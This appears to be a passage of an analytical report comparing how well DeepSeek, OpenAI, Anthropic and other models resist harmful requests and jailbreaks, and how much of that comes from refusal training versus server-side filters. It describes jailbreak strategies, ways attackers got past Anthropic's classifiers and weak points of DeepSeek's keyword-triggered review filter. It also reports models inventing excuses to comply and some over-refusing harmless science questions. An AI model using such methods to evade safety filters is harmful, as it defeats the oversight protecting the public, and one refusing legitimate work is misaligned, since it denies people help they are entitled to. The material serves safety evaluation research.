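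This argument assumes that the gains from extra training would survive a determined attack, but the evidence for that is weaker. Jiang's and Wang's teams, unlike Cisco, tested their models on fixed prompts and took one answer to each at a temperature of zero. SafeChain's training instructions also came from the same collection as its jailbreak test, so the model may have learned to recognise that collection's tactics without becoming harder to jailbreak in other ways.

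Jiang and colleagues tested the original R1 on 50 fixed jailbreak prompts at its normal temperature. About 28% of individual answers were unsafe, but when R1 answered each prompt five times, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 44% of the prompts.

Marjanović and colleagues suggested that R1 needed more safety training, but they also reported the most troubling result for that view. They used R1 to write jailbreaks for HarmBench requests and tried them on several models, including two small ones whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

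| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

Google had trained Gemma to refuse nearly all of these requests when they were asked plainly, but it did no better than R1 against the jailbreaks. With 200 requests per model, the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Safety training can evidently teach a model to refuse plain requests without making those refusals robust. All three models are open-weight, so the test doesn't show how much better OpenAI's or Anthropic's training would have worked against the jailbreaks.

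R1's safety training may have had the same limitation. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 15% of StrongREJECT's plain requests, compared with 45% for its largest distilled version, which had skipped the final stage. On the jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers to 37% and the distilled model to 33%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two models also differ in size and base model, so the final stage may not be the reason R1 did better on plain requests. If it was, it improved R1's coverage but did little for its robustness.

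There is some evidence against this view. In Wang and colleagues' test, the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had trained to refuse, gave unsafe answers to 43% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The distilled reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 12% after training on STAR-1. Yet the two had almost the same scores on StrongREJECT's plain requests, at 4.5% and 1.0% respectively. Training a model to reason about a policy may therefore protect it against jailbreaks better than ordinary safety training, at least when the attacker can't adapt.

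Too little safety training is a good explanation for the share of plain harmful requests that R1 answered, but a less certain one for how easily attackers overcame its refusals. Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues complicates even the first part. They made the distilled 7-billion-parameter model skip its chain of thought and answer immediately, with no extra training. Its unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 63.6% to 0.3%, and those to jailbreak prompts fell from 50.4% to 10.8%. The model could already refuse nearly all of the plain requests, but it answered most of them unsafely when it reasoned first.

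## The view that training for reasoning weakened refusals

When Jiang and colleagues made a distilled DeepSeek model answer without its chain of thought, it refused nearly every plain harmful request that it had answered after reasoning. The model could evidently still refuse. Another possible explanation for the 2025 results, then, is that training these models to reason weakened the refusals they already had or taught them to bypass those refusals.

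### How reasoning training could affect refusals

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A refusal can't be the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so it never scores above the group average. Over thousands of steps, the model learns to always produce an answer. The problems include no harmful requests, so this training doesn't directly teach the model to comply with them. However, the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, so the habit of always answering could spread to harmful requests.

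Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out what this implies for safety. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of each possible response to a prompt changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If neither refusing nor complying earns a reward on that request, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor before rescaling them to total 100%, so the model still refuses 90% of the time. If the factor for complying is twice as large, the refusal rate falls to 90 ÷ (90 + 2 × 10), or about 82%. Cho and colleagues conclude that refusals survive as long as success at the task is statistically independent of safety.

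The proof treats each prompt separately, so it cannot rule out that a habit learned on mathematics spreads to harmful requests. It also assumes a fixed reference model. DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so its penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change in total. Only experiments can show whether refusals drift in practice.

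Distillation could weaken refusals in a different way, because the smaller model learns by imitating complete examples. For the reasoning problems among its 800,000 examples, DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers, which excluded refusals. The distilled models were therefore trained on over 600,000 examples in which reasoning led to an answer, and they never received R1's safety reward.

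The chain of thought can also do harm by itself. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) graded R1's reasoning and final answers separately on four sets of harmful prompts, and the reasoning was less safe on all four. On a set of jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of the answers were safe but only 18.9% of the chains of thought. In one example, a user asked how to break into the United Nations' networks. R1 declined in its answer, but its reasoning went through several methods before noting that this was illegal, so anyone who could read the reasoning had the methods.

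### R1 compared with V3

DeepSeek's chat model, V3, is the closest relative of R1 without reasoning training. Both have the same base model and number of parameters. DeepSeek tested both on HarmBench without its external filters, and scored R1 once on the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Model and text graded | HarmBench safety score |
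|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0 |
| R1, final answer only | 58.0 |
| R1, reasoning and answer | 35.0 |

R1 scored 32 points below V3 when the grader saw everything. The loss divides into two parts:

67.0 − 58.0 = 9 points lost on the final answer

58.0 − 35.0 = 23 points lost by showing the reasoning

72% of the drop came from text a service could have hidden from its users. Every score corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 300, and with a sample that size, the 9-point difference is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

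OpenAI's o1, which keeps its chain of thought hidden, scored 84.0 in the same table, 49 points above R1's score when the grader also saw its reasoning. Nearly half of that gap disappears when the grader sees only R1's answers. However, a developer that releases weights cannot hide the reasoning, because anyone running the model on their own hardware can read all of its output. DeepSeek's safety reward rightly covered the chain of thought, but the training evidently did not make R1's reasoning as safe as intended.

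The copyright requests that DeepSeek blamed for R1's low score may account for part of the 23 points. A model that recalls a song's lyrics in its reasoning and then refuses to give them in its answer would fail only when the grader reads the reasoning. DeepSeek did not publish a breakdown by category, so this is a guess.

For an in-house test separate from HarmBench, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for 1,120 in all. Without filters, 17.6% of V3's responses were unsafe, compared with 25.2% of R1's. This 7.6-point gap is close to the 9-point gap for final answers on HarmBench. The two models were almost level on questions about discrimination, but R1's unsafe rate was 11.6 points higher on illegal activities and 15 points higher on harm to people, such as violence and privacy violations.

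Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, found a larger gap. They wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI. Averaged over four kinds of risk and both languages, the attack success rate was 42.3% for R1 and 11.1% for V3, a difference they give as 31.25 percentage points. In their summary, they report that R1's average rate was "30.4% higher" than V3's, also meaning percentage points, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

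Despite the name, this attack success rate comes from plain requests, so it measures coverage. Ying and colleagues attributed the gap between R1 and V3 to R1's exposed chain of thought, but they did not test R1 with its reasoning hidden. The language of the request mattered as much as the model. The gap averaged about 13 points in Chinese and about 49 in English.

The table compares these results with others on the same two models, all converted to the share of unsafe responses. The figures from Ying and colleagues are simple averages of their four categories.

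| Test | Type of prompt | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, final answer only (*DeepSeek-R1*) | plain | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| In-house questions (*DeepSeek-R1*) | plain | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Chinese-standard test, in Chinese (Ying and colleagues) | plain | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| Chinese-standard test, in English (Ying and colleagues) | plain | 12.9% | 62.2% |
| Government and company policies (Zhou and colleagues) | plain | 61.2% | 48.4% |
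| Help with cyberattacks (Zhou and colleagues) | plain | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks (*DeepSeek-R1*) | jailbreak | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| WildGuard prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | jailbreak | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1 did worse than V3 on five of the six plain tests, and Marjanović and colleagues also found it more prone to harmful output. R1 was safer by about 13 points on the sixth and largest test, which has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. R1 probably had weaker coverage than V3 overall, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the subject and language of the requests.

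Jailbreak tests gave conflicting results on whether R1 was less safe than V3. DeepSeek combined its in-house questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which raised V3's unsafe rate by 18.8 points and R1's by 60.7. By this measure, R1's main weakness was its poor robustness to jailbreaks. But Zhou and colleagues found R1 about 11 points safer than V3 on 810 prompts from WildGuard, a public dataset. In jailbreak tests by Ying and colleagues, V3 gave unsafe responses to 95–100% of the prompts in many categories, while R1 generally did so for 80–95%.

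The two outside results may have arisen because V3 was already close to failing every test, which left R1 little room to do worse. Reasoning may also have helped R1, since Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which it flagged the danger in its reasoning and gave a safer answer. Neither observation explains why V3 did so much better in DeepSeek's own test. The three teams used different jailbreaks and graders, and nobody has run all of them on both models.

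DeepSeek made V3 and R1 by training the same base model in two different ways. R1 never had V3's refusals, so even a consistent result would not show that reasoning training weakened them. DeepSeek saved three intermediate versions of R1 and published their coding results, but its safety report covers only V3 and the finished R1. Testing the intermediate versions on harmful requests would show whether refusals got worse during training, and at which stage.

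### Distilled models compared with chat models

DeepSeek made its largest distilled model by retraining Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on R1's examples. Meta had already trained Llama 3.3 to refuse, so the two models allow a before-and-after comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested both. The table gives the share of safe responses, so higher is better. It also includes o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI.

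| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-distilled Llama | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 95.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The distilled model was less safe on all four tests. The largest drop, 27 points, was on requests to run malicious code or otherwise misuse a tool that executes programs. The other drops were between 4 and 7 points, partly because Llama 3.3 already did badly on some of these tests. On the WildGuard jailbreaks, the order reversed again, with attacks succeeding on 82.1% of prompts for Llama 3.3 and 74.6% for the distilled model.

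Distillation thus seems to have made Llama refuse plain requests less often without making it easier to jailbreak, at least with fixed prompts. Zhou and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had inadvertently degraded Llama's safety training.

Reasoning also made the unsafe answers more useful to an attacker. In the phishing test, a grader rated each model's skill at manipulating its target from 0 to 5. Scores rose from 1.61 for Llama 3.3 to 1.96 for its distilled version, and from 2.17 for V3 to 2.89 for R1. More useful answers can also raise measured jailbreak rates, because a grader such as StrongREJECT can give a more capable model a higher score even if it refuses just as often.

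In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between reasoning models and matched chat models. On a set of adversarial prompts, the chat models had a safety score of 80% and the distilled reasoning models 20%. The grader saw only the final outputs, so the difference must have been in the answers themselves.

### Refusals before and after training

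DeepSeek's distilled models learned by imitation, so they can't show what reinforcement learning does to refusals. Cho and colleagues tested that effect by comparing eight reasoning models with their starting models. Six had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and two had learned from written reasoning examples. The researchers used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, and HarmBench's classifier was one of the graders.

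On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training on reasoning examples. Cho and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves safety.

The results for individual models support a weaker conclusion. Two of the six reinforcement learning models started from a mathematics model that answered most harmful prompts, and their harmful answers fell by about 9 and 20 points. The other four became slightly more harmful, so the average improvement comes entirely from the first two. R1's critics are concerned with what happens to a model that already refuses, and only three of the six started from such chat models. The table shows those three and the two supervised models, with the five collections combined.

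| Starting model | Added training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | reinforcement learning on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

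Reinforcement learning made all three chat models slightly worse. The largest increase was 4 points, compared with 15 and 34 points when the same 32-billion-parameter model learned from reasoning examples. The harm from s1.1 is striking because its training set had only about 1,000 examples, all technical problems or puzzles.

Kini and colleagues found the same order with a different measure. They gave models the beginnings of texts that tend to lead to offensive language and scored how toxic the continuations were. The average score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after supervised training. Toxic language is only loosely related to refusing dangerous requests, but the result suggests that supervised training disturbs a model's earlier training more than reinforcement learning does. After supervised training, models also refused 82.7% of simple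 questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5%, so their refusals had become badly matched to the requests as well as weaker.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, disagree with Cho and colleagues about reinforcement learning. They tested open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT's 313 plain harmful requests. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and with 60–95% after it. For two of the model families, that training used reinforcement learning alone. Yong and Bach graded only the final answers, so exposed reasoning doesn't account for the increase.

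Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Yong and Bach rated answers from 1 to 5 for harm and counted any score of 2 or more as a success, which included slightly harmful answers. They also fixed the length of the chain of thought at 500 tokens. Cho and colleagues used early stopping in the training they ran themselves, while one of the two model families Yong and Bach studied, Nvidia's Nemotron, came from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning. If refusals weaken gradually, a short run might do little damage and a long one a great deal. Measuring refusals at intervals during training would test this, but neither team did so.

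Yong and Bach's main contribution is to explain how the failure happens. They found that reasoning models often made up excuses for harmful requests when the user had given none, a behaviour they called self-jailbreaking. When a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, a model might suppose in its chain of thought that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other chains of thought treated the request as fiction or education.

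The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same 313 requests as safe or unsafe, they got 95–99% right. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought before justifying an answer. This matches the FlagEval group's finding that R1's reasoning showed awareness of the controversy in every request the group examined. It also explains why Jiang's model became safer without its chain of thought, because it could no longer reason its way to a justification.

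To test whether the excuses caused the harmful answers, Yong and Bach located one direction in s1.1-7B's internal activations that corresponds to compliance and another that corresponds to how harmful a request appears. They then took 102 chains of thought that contained an excuse and had the model rewrite the excusing sentence in each until it no longer excused the request. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either. When Yong and Bach artificially increased perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often.

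This is good evidence that excuses make harmful answers more likely in one small model. But only 20–60% of the successes across the models involved an excuse, so excuses do not explain all of them. The rest may come from a general increase in compliance, which Yong and Bach also measured in s1.1-7B before the model had written any reasoning.

Yong and Bach prevented the damage by adding just 50 examples from STAR-1, the dataset of policy-based reasoning, to s1.1-7B's original 1,000 or so training examples and retraining it. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway.

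### Reasoning models that resist better

The main objection to this view is that OpenAI also trained o1 and o3-mini with reinforcement learning, yet both resisted harmful requests far better than R1. In Cisco's test, jailbreaks succeeded far less often against o1-preview than against OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. In DeepSeek's test, jailbreaks raised o1's unsafe rate only from 9.0% to 12.1%. Later reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted all of FlagEval's jailbreak prompts. If reinforcement learning for reasoning necessarily destroyed refusals, these models should have been among the easiest to jailbreak.

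Alibaba's models showed the opposite pattern. In the Chinese part of the test by Ying and colleagues, its reasoning model QwQ-32B gave unsafe responses to 26.6% of plain requests, compared with 3.6% for its chat model Qwen-Max. The two models differ in more than reasoning, as do GPT-4o and o1-preview, so neither comparison is a controlled experiment. But learning to reason went with better refusals at OpenAI and worse refusals at Alibaba, so something else the companies did must matter.

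The objection has limits. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see the safety mechanisms of closed models, and filters on OpenAI's servers may have blocked some of the requests. o3-mini was also far from secure, since WildGuard's jailbreaks succeeded against it 56.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for R1. And OpenAI also trained its o-series models to reason about a safety policy, so the comparison does not show that capability rewards are harmless when nothing offsets them.

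Two experiments tested reinforcement learning with a reward that included safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared supervised training and reinforcement learning on STAR-1 for a reasoning model. Supervised training made the model much safer and left its mathematics score about the same, while reinforcement learning improved safety and slightly raised the score. *CHASE* (2026) used GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, to teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests that an attacker had reworded. The model refused none of these requests before training and 48% afterward.

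The second experiment also shows why a little safety training can fail. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If a model complies every time and always gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *CHASE* reports that its chat model answered so consistently that the training signal was close to zero. The model needed a second, supervised stage on its best refusals before it refused reliably. R1 may have had the same problem on some of its harmlessness questions, because DeepSeek introduced the safety reward only after the model had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples that ended in an answer.

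## The view that closed models are protected by filters around them

None of the 2025 comparisons separated the closed models from the filters on their developers' servers. If those filters did most of the blocking, the gap between open and closed models is weak evidence of how well each company had trained its model to refuse.

DeepSeek produced some of the best evidence for this view by testing the same R1 weights with and without its filter. On HarmBench, R1's safety score was 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it, while o1 scored 84.0.

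### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek runs what it calls a risk control system on its official service. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it works as follows:

1. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of words that are common in risky conversations.
2. If a word matches, the system puts the question and R1's answer into a prompt with 11 written safety standards and sends it to V3.
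3. V3 analyses the answer and lists the numbers of any standards it breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none.
4. The system uses this review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

Under the first standard, V3 must watch for jailbreaks, such as role-play and leading questions, and count unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Other standards cover advice on crimes such as hacking or making weapons, discriminatory language, invented private data, and compliance with local laws and policies.

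The keyword list keeps costs down because V3 reads only the flagged conversations, but a harmful request that contains none of the listed words is never reviewed. The check runs after R1 has answered, so the system can withdraw a harmful answer but cannot stop R1 from writing it. DeepSeek does not say whether users can read the answer before it is withdrawn.

DeepSeek measured the filter's effect by asking its 1,120 in-house questions, first plainly and then combined with jailbreak templates. GPT-4o graded each response as safe, unsafe or rejected. A rejection could be the model's own bare refusal or an automatic message from a filter. The figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies ran.

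| Model | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
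| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

On plain questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 points but raised its rejections by 21.7 points. The 5-point difference came from blocking answers the grader had rated safe, which usually acknowledged the risk and warned the user. DeepSeek prefers such answers to a flat rejection, so it counted this as a drawback. All the questions were about risky subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations.

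The filter removed 95% of R1's unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts, compared with 66% of its unsafe answers to plain questions. One possible reason is that jailbreak templates are long and contain more of the words on the filter's word list. Another is that V3 had explicit instructions to look for manipulation. But the templates were fixed, and DeepSeek chose both the attacks and the defence. A real attacker would keep rewording the prompt until an answer got past the filter, and DeepSeek did not test that.

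The filter also helped in other languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. This scoring favours a filter, because blocking an unsafe answer gains four points and blocking a safe one loses only a point.

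DeepSeek concluded that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. It also inferred from o1's high rejection rate that OpenAI used a strict filter, although a model trained to refuse curtly would produce the same rate.

The table gives a reason to doubt that missing filters explain R1's result. Qwen2.5, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba that DeepSeek listed as having no filter, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts. That was about the same rate as GPT-4o's and only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and those two were tested with any filters they had. V3 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 36.4%, and R1 without a filter did so more than twice as often as either Qwen2.5 or V3. A filter would have hidden R1's weakness, but the lack of one doesn't explain why R1 was so much weaker than Qwen2.5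 and V3.

### Requests that never reached o3-mini

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, show how a filter can affect the result for a closed model. They used an automated tool to write 1,260 harmful prompts that combined 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. OpenAI gave them early access to a test version of o3-mini through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. They ran the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on their own server. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked as unsafe or uncertain.

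The researchers confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from the distilled R1 (12.0%). But OpenAI's API had rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%) with a policy violation message, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The researchers counted these rejections as safe and acknowledged that they had in effect tested OpenAI's whole API, since they could not turn off the blocking.

It is possible to work out how badly o3-mini would have had to do on the blocked prompts to match the distilled R1:

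(151 − 15) ÷ 565 = 24%

Of the 695 prompts that got through the filter, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or about 2%. To close the gap between the models, that rate would have had to be about 11 times as high on the blocked prompts. This is possible, but unlikely if the blocked prompts were the more blatant ones, which a trained model usually recognises most easily. The filter therefore makes the tenfold difference unreliable, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

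The same team had already given these prompts to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the API did not block prompts in this way. Before any checks by hand, GPT-3.5 marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, compared with 161 for the distilled R1 and 20 for o3-mini. Even without the filter, then, these two models gave between a third and a half as many unsafe answers as the distilled R1. The further drop to 20 for o3-mini could be due to the filter, its safety training or both.

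### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed tests of its filters, the constitutional classifiers described earlier. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues took the examples that a model without safety training had generated from their list of topics. They translated and paraphrased these and rewrote them using known jailbreak techniques, to train the classifiers on the same content in many forms. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers would learn not to block it.

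Once the output classifier has stopped an answer, it can't reverse the decision, so what matters in use is the highest estimate of harm it has made so far. Training only on the highest estimate can be unstable, because each example then corrects the classifier at a single token. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the estimate at each token and moved gradually to the highest one:

training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

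Here ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

They first built a prototype, used it to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of the 113 reported attempts got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful attempts mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or got the model to write very long answers, which picked up points from the automatic grader.

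The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. The new version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

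### Later versions and their costs

In further tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that could get past the first generation. One scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it. The other had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Both also made the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined these methods.

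This is why the researchers switched to an "exchange classifier," which judges the answer together with the conversation. Because it uses a larger model to check answers, it cost 50% more to run than the first generation. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so the exchange classifier checked only about 10% of traffic.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's own internal activations. The model has to produce these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

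final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they are more accurate than either alone.

People trying to break each version sent it hundreds of thousands of queries. In the table, an attack is a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

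| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Refused real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row is a rebuilt version with new thresholds, so its refusal rate is lower than the 0.38 points measured in 2025. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

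The amount of computation clearly fell by a lot, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first-generation system, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found in the two systems combined. The corresponding chance for the final system is about one in seven. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers do not think this mattered much.

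Every version could be broken. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic also reported that one universal jailbreak for the first generation had been found in a bug bounty. Sharma and colleagues reported none in their bounty, so it probably came from a later challenge.

The refusal rate for ordinary traffic also understates how often scientists are refused, because their questions are more likely to resemble restricted ones. Anthropic deliberately gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, a larger safety margin than before, so they block more harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, the score on graduate-level science questions was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions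 Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of these questions, none of which was an attempt to cause harm. Its overall score on Vals AI's main index hardly changed.

### A closed model with its classifiers off

Sharma and colleagues also tested the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers, a comparison that outsiders cannot make. They used thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, with techniques that the classifiers had not seen in training. When the model had only its trained refusals, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%.

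This is the strongest evidence that filters matter. A closed model from a company that invests heavily in safety failed almost as badly without its filters as R1 did in DeepSeek's test. However, the 86% is not a typical jailbreak rate. Sharma and colleagues discarded every attack that failed on a model without safety training, which left attacks much stronger than those used in most of the 2025 comparisons. They also counted an answer as a success if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer and at least two harmful ones.

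They also measured each layer separately on a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty programme:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Trained refusals stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The rates are low throughout, probably because many participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. They were also attacking a system that included Claude's refusals, so they designed their prompts partly to defeat those refusals. Even so, both tests suggest that Claude's refusals gave little protection against determined attackers.

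Most of the gap that Cisco measured in January 2025, however, probably came from the models themselves. Cisco's algorithm succeeded on 100% of requests to R1 but only about 36% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a paper from the same month, Sharma and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most commonly deployed with harmlessness training alone. The classifiers were still experimental. Anthropic could have had other filters in place, but Sharma and colleagues called this version "unguarded".

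The classifiers also cover few subjects. Sharma and colleagues trained them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in the second test on chemical weapons alone. Six of HarmBench's seven categories are about something else, so a weapons classifier can't explain why a model refuses requests in those categories, such as one for a threatening letter.

In 2026, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing biological weapons. By that standard, many of the successes in the 2025 tests would not count either. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers and Cisco's figures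 for whole models therefore measure different things, though both are called jailbreak rates.

### Hosted models without effective filters

A developer's control of the server is not enough to protect a model from jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that three simple attacks on the later model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made through the company's own API, succeeded 98–100% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas the attacks on Anthropic's first-generation classifiers had made Claude noticeably worse at science.

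This is far from the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1 with its filter. DeepSeek may not run its risk control system on the API, which serves software developers, or may have changed the system since 2025. The attacks may also have avoided the keywords or got past the reviewing model. Struppek and colleagues could see only the answers, so their test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that hosting a model doesn't protect it unless the developer also runs an effective filter.

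The official American tests do not separate refusal training from filters either. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public would use them, with their classifiers on. It ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added. This comparison is fair for someone who wants to know what a malicious user could get from each model, but it cannot show whether one developer trained its model to refuse better than another. CAISI also warned that the developers' own APIs might give different results.

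CAISI could have made that comparison, because it had access to versions of the closed models without their system-level safeguards. It used these versions to measure the models' capabilities, since refusals would have lowered the scores, but it published no jailbreak results for them. One of the capability tests still provides some evidence about the models' own refusals. In that test, the models had to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working exploits. With filters off and trained refusals on, Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the possible milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%.

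Those refusals evidently did not stop either model from doing much of the work. But security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons, so this does not show that the models would have answered openly malicious requests. A developer that wants to serve those researchers may use classifiers and account checks to decide who gets help, rather than train its model to refuse such work. Without its filters, such a closed model could look more permissive than its developer intended it to be in public use.

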